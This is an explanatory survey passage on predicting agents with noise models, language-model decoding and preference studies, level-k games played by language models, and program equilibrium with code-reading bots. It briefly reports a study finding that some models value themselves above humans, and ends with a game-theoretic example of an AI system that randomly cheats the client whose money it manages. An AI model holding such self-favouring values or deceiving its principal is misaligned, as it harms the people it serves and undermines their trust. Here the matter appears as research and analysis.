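Suppose there are six actions and ε is 0.1. A correct prediction then multiplies a program's weight by 0.9, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02, which is 45 times smaller. If two programs start with the same weight, and "patrol clockwise" predicts 19 of 20 actions while "walk to the green block" predicts 16, the odds are about 91,000 to 1 in favour of patrolling.

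ROTE would suit the clock machine, which picks A for the first 42 seconds of every minute. If the record includes the time, a language model could propose programs with different switching times, and Bayes' rule would give the most weight to the one that switches closest to 42 seconds.

ROTE describes the agent's policy without dividing it into what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function, so it doesn't identify what the agent wants. This avoids having to tell goals from biases, but it gives little guidance to an observer who wants to help the agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that predicting an agent's internal states may amount to inferring its beliefs, if beliefs are just dispositions to act, but they acknowledge that this needs testing.

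### Tests against inverse planning and imitation

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three other methods. AutoToM does inverse planning, using a language model to suggest goals and beliefs and then working out which of them best explain the agent's actions. Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to imitate recorded agents. The simplest method asks a language model what the agent will do next.

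The first test of ROTE used a gridworld with coloured blocks and ten hand-written routines, such as patrolling the walls, moving in an L shape and carrying a green block to a corner. ROTE predicted both the next action and the next ten actions significantly better than the other methods. It also needed no training on other agents, whereas behaviour cloning learned from 900 recorded runs.

Jha and colleagues reject the explanation that ROTE simply noticed repetition, because its accuracy had an "extremely low" correlation with how often agents repeated themselves. The correlation was 0.06 for repeated actions, which fits that description, but 0.30 for repeated positions, which is modest rather than negligible.

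Given 20 steps of an agent's behaviour, ROTE also predicted its next ten actions in a different grid without updating the programs. Its predictions were less accurate than in the original grid but more accurate than those of the other methods. A program such as "follow the wall" applies to any room with walls, although the moves it produces will be different.

In the human studies, ten people acted out the ten routines, and 25 others watched some of this behaviour for 20 steps and predicted the next five. ROTE again did better than the other methods and was about as accurate as the human predictors. It was better than people at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. People were better at predicting clockwise patrols and someone moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

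The result is weaker evidence about human behaviour because the participants had instructions to follow a routine, which is what ROTE assumes agents do. A person who decides for themselves what to do with the blocks might be much harder to describe in a few lines of Python.

Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE in Partnr, a simulator in which robots do household chores such as finding a plate and cleaning it. The agents were themselves language models, could see only part of the house, and had no hand-written programs to follow. ROTE predicted their next action significantly better than AutoToM and behaviour cloning did. The other methods had some success predicting actions that moved objects, but struggled to predict cleaning and turning things on and off. The task was fairly limited, because the observer made only one prediction, near the end of each run, and had to name only which of 19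 tools the agent would use, not what it would use the tool on.

### The cost of a program, and its limits

ROTE takes longer to make its first prediction than behaviour cloning or a single language model query, because it has to write and compare programs. Later predictions take almost no time because the observer only has to run the programs again. The other methods that use language models have to generate new text for each step, so ROTE soon becomes faster overall when the observer needs to predict many steps ahead.

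An observer using ROTE needs less advance knowledge than one using SIPS, because they don't have to specify a list of goals, a heuristic or a search algorithm. The language model supplies the candidate programs from what it has learned about how agents tend to behave. But ROTE can only use Bayes' rule to choose among those programs. If none of them resembles the agent's routine, it favours the closest one, and the error rate ε has to account for the actions that program doesn't predict. Replacing poor programs improved early predictions when there were few candidates, but made less difference when there were many.

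The observer also has to decide what form the programs should take. Jha and colleagues tried requiring them to be finite-state machines, which switch between a fixed set of modes such as "patrol" and "chase". This did not make predictions worse for the hand-written routines, which were finite-state machines themselves. For human players, describing such a machine to the language model but letting it write the code freely worked best. In the household simulator, the requirement made predictions significantly worse. Jha and colleagues think inverse planning may suit the simulator's agents better, since these agents pursue goals and have to react to things they didn't expect to find.

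## Language models as the observed agent

ROTE uses a language model to describe other agents, but a language model can also be the agent that an observer wants to predict. It is convenient to study in some ways, because an experimenter can ask it the same question a thousand times and part of its randomness comes from a known line of code.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a program called the decoder uses the scores to pick one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the usual method. If zᵢ is the score of token i, then

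P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. This is softmax with 1/T in place of β. In their example, a customer-service agent chooses between four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
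| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The decoder draws from these probabilities with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose starting state determines its whole output. An observer with a copy of the model, the exact text it received and the state of the generator could therefore predict every token. For anyone else, each token is effectively a random draw weighted by the probabilities.

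A temperature of zero usually makes the decoder choose the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw, but the agent may still behave differently on the next run. Hydari and Iqbal list several other sources of variation. A server processes requests from several customers in a batch, and the batch size can change how it rounds numbers, which matters if two tokens are almost tied. The agent may retrieve different documents or find that a database has changed. The software that reads the agent's reply may fail and make the agent try again. Small differences also grow, because one changed token can turn "look up the order" into "escalate the case", and from then on the agent sees different information. If an observer attributes all of this variation to the model's β, the estimate will partly reflect the server and the database.

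### Temperature and β

Suppose that a model's preferences determine its scores, so that an option with utility U gets a score of βU. The decoder divides the score by T, so the probability of each option is proportional to

exp((β/T)U).

A model with β = 2 sampled at a temperature of 2 has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 1 sampled at a temperature of 1, because β and T affect the choices only through the ratio β/T. An observer who knows T can correct for it, but can still infer only the product of β and U, as with any softmax chooser.

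This assumes that the model makes its choice with a single token. Most agents write a plan or some reasoning first, and the temperature applies to every token. Suppose a model can start its reply with any of four words. One has a probability of 40% and always leads to a refund. The other three have 20% each and always lead to a refusal. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses 60% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before they are rescaled, which gives 0.16 for the refund and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the refusal, so the model now grants the refund 57% of the time. An observer who treated temperature as noise around a fixed preference would conclude that the preference had reversed.

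Some decoders also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If the decoder in the customer-service example keeps only the most likely actions that together reach 80%, the agent never asks a question at a temperature of 1. No finite β produces a probability of zero, so a softmax observer would infer that the model scores questions far below escalation, when the two scores differ by only 0.35.

### Preferences from forced choices

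Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' answers fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt showed a model two of these, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm picked the most informative ones. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, sampled repeatedly and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

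They then fitted Thurstone's version of random utility, in which the value of each outcome o varies around a mean μ(o) with a standard deviation σ(o). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each outcome has its own σ, so this model is more flexible than softmax. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. If σ(y) is 5, the figure falls to 58%. An outcome about which the model answers erratically thus gets a large σ, whatever makes the answers erratic.

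Across 23 models, larger ones had more definite preferences and answered more consistently when the researchers varied how they asked a question. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Utility functions also fitted the larger models' preferences better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and they report some disturbing values, including cases of models valuing themselves above humans.

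### Order effects and forced answers

Presenting the options in both orders and averaging the answers treats any effect of the order as noise. A model that always answers "A" chooses x half the time and y half the time, so the utility model describes it as indifferent between them, even though an observer who kept the two orders separate could predict every answer.

The effect is subtler when a model has both a preference and a bias towards the option listed first. Suppose its preference for x adds 1 to the log odds of choosing x, and the bias adds 2 to the log odds of choosing the first option. It then chooses x 95% of the time when x comes first and 27% of the time when x comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to log odds of 0.45. This still shows that the model prefers x, but understates the strength of the preference by more than half. With a bias of 4, the average would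 be 52%. If the bias is stronger for some questions than for others, the fitted utilities will mix the strength of the model's preferences with the strength of the bias.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured effects of this kind in five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format. Sometimes they reversed the order of the answers, so that "not at all important" came first instead of "very important", and sometimes they asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. Every model's answers changed significantly, often by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The temperature was zero, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

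Khan and colleagues also object to forcing a model to choose. They report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when the model could say it was indifferent. One of the original questions was whether to save ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. A model that considers these equally good still has to pick one. If it settled ties by picking the country that comes first in the alphabet, it would choose Nigeria whichever option was listed first, and its preferences would never form a cycle. A utility function would fit its answers perfectly and rank the world's countries in alphabetical order. A rule for breaking ties would therefore pass the tests for consistency and be counted as a set of values.

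Developers train models to be tactful, so a model that is allowed to say it is indifferent might do so on any sensitive question, even if it would favour one side when it had to act. Observers could learn more by checking whether the fitted utilities predict what a model does in a practical task. Khan and colleagues tried something close to this by asking models to judge pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The preferences implicit in these judgements were also unstable across formats.

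The low rate of cycles still needs an explanation, because a model that answered at random would produce many more. Large models follow some consistent procedure when they compare outcomes. Whether this procedure amounts to a preference depends on whether it also holds when the questions are asked differently.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Games have stated payoffs, so an observer doesn't have to infer what a player is trying to achieve (assuming that the player wants points). But the value of an action now depends on what the other players do. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to combine noisy choice with reasoning about others. In its logit form, player i chooses action a with probability

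σᵢ(a) = exp(βUᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(βUᵢ(a′, σ₋ᵢ)),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' choice probabilities, Uᵢ is the average payoff against them, and the sum runs over all of i's actions a′. The same equation must hold for every player at once, so everyone makes errors but correctly anticipates everyone else's. The stag hunters who each chose stag half the time were in an equilibrium of this kind.

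The general theory allows other distributions of errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) cites a 2008 proof by Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok that quantal response equilibrium has no testable content unless the observer restricts the distribution of errors.

Suppose action L pays 10 and action R pays nothing, yet a player chooses R 90% of the time. Let the player's valuation of R include an error of +11 in 90% of rounds and −99 in the other 10%. The error averages zero, and R looks better than L in exactly 90% of rounds. An observer can construct errors like this for every player and every action, so any behaviour is an equilibrium of noisy players who have correct expectations about each other's behaviour.

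Defenders of the theory reply that nobody uses it without restrictions. If the errors on L and R are independent and have the same distribution, the difference between them is symmetric around zero, and the player can't choose R more than half the time. The logit form is stricter. Suppose three actions pay 3, 2 and 0, and a player chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The first two frequencies imply a β of 0.51 and the last two imply 0.20, so no single β fits and the logit model fails. But the observer can't tell whether the player isn't responding to the payoffs as the theory says, or is doing so with errors that have a different distribution.

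### Steps of reasoning in the 11–20 game

Level-k models drop the assumption that players anticipate each other correctly. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the 11–20 game in 2012 to make these levels visible. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The obvious request for someone who ignores the other player is 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, to 19 is 18, and to 18 is 17. A player who requests 17 has apparently reasoned three steps ahead.

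A request for 17 shekels could also be an error. Suppose a noisy player thinks the other player is equally likely to make any request from 11 to 20. Any request from 11 to 19 then has a one-in-ten chance of earning the bonus, which adds 2 shekels on average. So 19 is worth 21 shekels, 18 and 20 are each worth 20, and 17 is worth 19. With β = 1, softmax gives 17 a probability of 7%. If one player in ten reasons at level 3 and the rest are all noisy in this way, there is about a 62% chance that a player who requests 17 is a level-3 reasoner. If one player in fifty reasons at level 3, the chance is 23%.

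A perfect reasoner might also request 17. In the Nash equilibrium, players randomise so that every request they use has an expected payoff of 20 shekels. The expected payoff of requesting 16 is 16 plus 20 times the chance that the other player requests 17, so that chance must be 20%. How the observer interprets a single request therefore depends on how common they think each kind of player is. To tell the explanations apart, the observer can change the size of the bonus or the gap that earns it, and see which explanation better predicts the player's new requests.

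### Fitting β to language models

Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven language models play 1,855 games against each other and themselves. Their paper corrects an earlier version of the study, and many of its findings are about how such measurements go wrong.

One of the games, Strategic Claim, involves bluffing. Each player gets a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3 points. Players also decide which claims to challenge. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the accused player gains 2. In the equilibrium the researchers calculated, players bluff whenever they have a 1 or a 2 and are otherwise honest. They therefore bluff in two-thirds of the rounds in which they have 3 or less.

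The table shows how often each language model bluffed with 3 or less, and the β that best fitted all its claims. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted two models to part of the data and used them to predict whether the player would bluff in other games. Each figure in those columns is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted model gave to what the player did.

| Language model | Bluff rate | Fitted β | Prediction from one bluff rate | Prediction from logit choice |
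|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0.53 | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.62 | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.77 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 0.85 | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 1.11 | 70% | 50% |

The logit model predicted bluffs hardly better than a coin toss. A single number for each player, with no strategy in it, did at least as well as every game-theoretic model that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. The equilibrium's overall rate of two-thirds predicted Claude Haiku and DeepSeek about equally well, but not because they were playing the equilibrium strategy. Haiku bluffed with 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s, whereas in equilibrium it would always bluff with a 1 and never with a 3.

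The fitted β is hard to interpret for several reasons. Doubling all the payoffs would halve it. The formula for each claim's value comes from the earlier version of the study, whose payoffs differ from those in the game the models played. The researchers also collected all the data at a temperature of 1, so β includes the decoder's contribution. They tried four temperatures with Claude Haiku and found no clear trend in its bluffing, but ten games at each temperature were too few to separate that contribution from the rest of β.

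In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all six models with usable data cooperated in at least 85% of rounds, yet their fitted β was practically zero, which normally indicates random choice. This is probably because the researchers' formula usually assigns a higher value to defecting against a cooperative partner. No positive β can make the lower-valued action more likely, so the best fit is a β near zero, which predicts both actions about equally often. A β of zero can therefore describe an agent that behaves very regularly but whose goals the observer has got wrong.

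### Missing answers and changed wording

Some of the recorded choices were defaults that the software filled in when a model gave no answer. The researchers had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In Strategic Claim, the software recorded a default claim of 1 for 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it recorded a default defection for 78% of its turns, and the earlier version of the study had credited the model with "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer looked perfectly rational. Fitting a noise model to the recorded actions can't reveal this kind of error, which the researchers found by reading the raw replies.

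They also found that wording can affect models' choices as much as it affects answers to opinion surveys. They described Strategic Claim in three ways without changing the payoffs. Claude Haiku bluffed 58–59% of the time with all three descriptions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original description, 67% with a formal one and 65% with a minimal one. The cause is unclear, because only the original used the word "bluff" and it also displayed the range of permitted claims less prominently. A β fitted to GPT-4o-mini's choices under the original description would be useless for predicting its choices under the other two.

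### Opponents of known depth

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) look for games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. Some games that earlier researchers used lack this property. In one negotiation game, the best reply is to claim whatever the other player leaves. If a level-0 player claims seven books out of ten, a level-1 player claims three and a level-2 player claims seven again, so an observer can't distinguish two steps of reasoning from none.

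They use four games, and change the familiar ones so that a model can't simply remember the published answer:

- In a modified 11–20 game, players request between 50 and 70. They get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player, or 8 for exactly one less. The levels choose 70, 68, 66 and so on.
- In an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins a prize of 12. Level 0 bids nothing, and each level bids one more than the last.
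- In a demand game, players divide a prize of 20. If their demands add up to more than that, only the lower demand is paid, at 80%. Level 0 demands 20, and each level demands one less until level 9, which demands 11. Level 10 demands 9.
- In a ring of five players, each requests between 1 and 20. Asking for exactly three less than the left neighbour earns a bonus of 10, and asking for exactly seven more than the right neighbour earns 3. The levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13.

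The ring game tests for a possible shortcut. In the other games, a model could work out the first step and repeat it without reasoning about anyone. In the ring game, a model that kept subtracting three would choose 8 at level 4 instead of 18.

Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro each played against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past actions, which the researchers drew from a softmax distribution centred on the right action for the opponent's level. A model was correct if it played exactly one level above its opponent. The table gives the range across the four models, with past actions drawn at β = 10, the least noisy setting.

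| Game | Reasoning described | Past actions only | Past actions only, within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 81–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 77.5–89.5% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |

When the prompt described the opponent's reasoning, three of the models were usually right, although Gemma tended to fail when it needed nine or ten steps. Claude Sonnet was right only about half the time, but it was within one level in at least 91% of trials in every game. A noise model would give it a low β, but its errors are better described as a tendency to stop one step too soon beyond level 4. Its written reasoning supports this, because the individual steps were correct but the chain was too short. Depth may not have caused the problem, since the prompts also changed at that point. The prompts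 described opponents up to level 3 in ordinary language ("a deeply strategic thinker") and stated the level of all the others.

The models' actions also matched the beliefs they stated in their written reasoning. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted these beliefs without seeing the actions. The match doesn't prove that the written reasoning caused the actions, but an observer who could read the reasoning would have predicted the actions well.

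### Replying to a noisy opponent

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that in some games the models became much less accurate when they had to infer an opponent's level from its past actions. But the scoring assumes that a good player replies to the opponent's most common action and ignores the others as noise, even though the others also affect which reply has the highest payoff.

In the auction, the researchers' formula makes a level-6 opponent bid 6 in 63% of rounds, 7 in 23%, 8 in 9%, and 9 or 10 in 4%. The researchers count 7 as the correct bid against it, but a bid of 7 earns 2.1 on average, while 8 earns 3.0 and 9 earns 2.7. A model that maximised its payoff, as the prompt asked, would bid 8, and the researchers would score it as reasoning one level too far.

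The same happens against every opponent from level 1 to level 8. Against level 9, the best bid is the one the researchers count as correct. Against level 0, whose past bids are random, the best bid is 10 and the "correct" one is 1. A player who knew exactly how these opponents behave and always chose the best bid would therefore be marked correct 10% of the time and within one level 90% of the time. The four models were marked correct 10–18% of the time and within one level 77.5–89.5% of the time.

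The gap is wider in the demand game. A level-5 opponent demands 15 about half the time and usually a little less otherwise. Against this opponent, the "correct" reply of 14 earns 5.5 on average, while 12 earns 8.4. But 12 is two levels away from 14, so it counts as wrong even by the looser standard.

In the modified 11–20 game, the models had trouble only at the ends of the range. Against level-9 opponents, the expected answer was 50, but the models requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to level 0. Under their formula, this opponent requests 52 in 76% of rounds, so requesting 50 earns about 68 on average, while requesting 70 always earns 70.

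Given these calculations, the low scores in the auction and the demand game are weak evidence that the models misunderstood their opponents. The calculations don't show how the models reached their answers, and they don't explain the results in the ring game.

In some trials, a model wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice. Claude Sonnet did this in 6% of trials and DeepSeek in 66%. Accuracy was higher in these trials for all four models, rising from 19% to 40% for Sonnet and from 10% to 21% for DeepSeek. Zhang and Sarkar see this as a benefit of thinking about other minds. Another possible explanation is that a model that thinks in levels is more likely to give the answer that a level-based score rewards, even when a different action would earn more.

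## Programs that read each other's code

A player in the 11–20 game has to guess how many steps ahead the other player is thinking. If both players were computer programs that could read each other's source code, neither would have to guess. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1980s, mostly with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player earns.

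| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose an observer plays this game against a counterpart that cooperates with a fixed probability p. Cooperating earns 3p on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, which is positive for every p, so a more accurate noise model wouldn't change the decision. If both players reason like this, they both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

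The calculation assumes that p stays the same whatever the observer does. This is false if the counterpart reads the observer's program before acting, because submitting a different program may change the counterpart's response.

### Program equilibrium

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

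The simplest program that sustains cooperation is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so that player earns at most 1. (CliqueBot needs its own code for the comparison, but a program can be written to reproduce its own source. Programmers call such programs quines.)

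CliqueBot is brittle because it compares text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that someone in another community might write a slightly different version, and the two versions would defect against each other. Even an extra comment, which doesn't change what the program does, would be enough to cause this.

Reading code also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that the players can achieve any combination of average payoffs that independent choices could produce, as long as each player gets at least what they can guarantee themselves, which is 1 in this game. For example, Ann's program could cooperate if Bob's code matches a particular text, and Bob's could cooperate 40% of the time if Ann's matches another. Ann then earns 1.2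 on average and Bob earns 4.2. Ann has no reason to change her program, because Bob's would then always defect and she would earn at most 1.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

A program can avoid CliqueBot's problem by looking at what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, published the first program that does this by searching for a proof. A later version is called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

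1. Read the other program's code.
2. Search through all proofs of up to k characters for one that the other program will cooperate with DupocBot.
3. Cooperate if there is such a proof, and otherwise defect.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also describe programs once each program has a number. As long as the system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it defects against a program that always defects. If k is large enough, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

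It's harder to see that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, because each does so only if it can prove that the other will. Both proof searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot. If P is provable, each copy will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. This implication follows from DupocBot's code, so the formal system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

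Löb's theorem may seem to produce a proof from nothing. To see why it works, take a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then P is true". (Logicians have known how to construct sentences that refer to themselves like this since Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s.)

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. L and the fact that L is provable together imply P, so P is provable.
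2. We already know that if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. This is exactly what L says, so we have proved L.
4. Since L is provable, P is true. The system can follow all these steps, so it can prove P.

DupocBot needs the limit k because no program can work out in general whether a statement has a proof of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies of DupocBot cooperate whenever k is large enough. The two copies are also in equilibrium, because a player could earn more than 3 only by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

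### What the code doesn't reveal

CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Even so, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because Löb's theorem applies to them in the same way as it does to DupocBot. If the copies found a proof that they both defect, they would both defect, and by Löb's theorem this implies that such a proof exists and that they find it.

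Until recently, nobody knew what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles this for a particular proof system. The system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot will defect. If both found proofs, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, but DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. So neither finds a proof, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs above, DupocBot's player earns 5 and CupodBot's earns nothing.

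A program that can read all of its counterpart's code may still be unable to predict what the counterpart will do. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If there were such a proof, the program would find it and cooperate, so the proof would be wrong. There can't be one, so the search fails and the program defects. We can work this out, but an observer limited to proofs of at most k characters can't prove it. In general, proving that a search will fail can take more characters than the search allows.

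A limit on the length of proofs causes trouble for PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues designed to exploit programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore earns 5 against an unconditional cooperator, where DupocBot earns only 3. To cooperate with DupocBot, PrudentBot has to prove that DupocBot's search would fail against a defector. Without a limit on length, it can do this by assuming that the proof system is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove everything. With a limit, nobody knows whether the proof is short enough. In their main set of twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues settle the outcomes for 69 of the 78 pairs. The other nine depend on the same open question about proof length.

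These searches would also take far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out their results mathematically and checked them with a proof assistant. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do, even with access to all its weights.

### Ending the regress with a little noise

A program could also run the other program and copy its action. This works even if the other program is very hard to understand. But if both programs do it, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever.

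Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small amount of deliberate randomness. The ε-grounded bot works as follows:

1. With probability ε, cooperate straight away.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do what it does.

When two of these bots meet, each new simulation has a probability ε of being the last. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average and exceeds 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. The two bots therefore always cooperate, and an observer who saw only their actions could not detect the randomness, which affects only how long they take.

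Oesterheld compares the bot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The programs play only once, and the earlier rounds take place in simulation.

If ε is too large, the other player can take advantage of the bot's willingness to cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates with the bot with probability q. The bot then cooperates with probability

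p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

The program behaves in the same way whether it is playing or being simulated, because it receives the same input. Its actual action is independent of the bot's, so its player earns on average

3pq + 5p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4p − q − pq.

A program that always defects has q = 0 and earns 1 + 4ε. This is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating only if ε is above one half. But a program that defects occasionally can do better. Substituting for p gives

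1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

The slope of this curve at q = 1 is 1 − 3ε. If ε is above one third, the slope is negative, so a program that cooperates slightly less than always earns more than 3. If ε is one third or less, the player's earnings rise all the way to q = 1, because the curve bends downwards and its slope at q = 1 is still not negative, so mutual cooperation is the best any program can achieve against the bot.

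At ε = 0.4, for instance, always defecting earns only 2.6, but cooperating 83% of the time earns about 3.02. This small gain is enough to break the equilibrium.

The limit depends on the payoffs. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does. The player's average payoff is then linear in q, so occasional defection is never better than both always cooperating and always defecting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds for this game. With a reward of 5, defecting gains 2 points when the other player cooperates and 1 otherwise, so a player gains by defecting rarely, while the bot still cooperates most of the time.

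The ε-grounded bot and DupocBot also cooperate with each other, although one uses simulation and the other uses proofs. The ε-grounded bot either cooperates immediately or copies DupocBot, so it cooperates if DupocBot does. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that the ε-grounded bot will. These facts show that if the ε-grounded bot's cooperation is provable, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is therefore provable, so both bots cooperate. CliqueBot defects against both.

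The ε-grounded bot also has disadvantages. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates with probability ε and earns 1 − ε instead of 1. It also doesn't extend easily to games with more than two players. With three players, each program that doesn't cooperate straight away has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. If ε is 0.1, the simulations eventually stop only about 11% of the time.

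Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to set in advance how many levels of simulation to run, then passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so that they stop sooner. With the shared sequence, simulation can support practically all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove that without it, programs that rely on simulation cannot support some of these outcomes.

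### When looking has a cost

All these programs can inspect their counterpart without any deduction from their payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a case in which only one player can simulate the other, and a fixed amount is deducted from that player's payoff when it does.

Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If it isn't, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice can walk away, or she can spend $7,000 to simulate the system and find out what it will do.

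If Bobble never cheated, Alice wouldn't pay for the simulation, and Bobble could then cheat safely. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise:

- Bobble cheats 7% of the time. A simulation then saves Alice an average of 7% of $100,000, which is exactly what it costs, so she has no reason to prefer either simulating or trusting blindly.
- Alice simulates five times out of six. Bobble earns $25,000 by being honest, and a one-in-six chance of $150,000 by cheating, so it is also indifferent.

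Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. (In another kind of equilibrium, Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away.)

An observer who recorded only what the system did could fit an error rate of 7%, which would predict its behaviour well until the price of a simulation changed. If the price fell to $3,500, Bobble would cheat 3.5% of the time, while Alice would simulate as often as before. To predict this, the observer needs to know why Bobble randomises.

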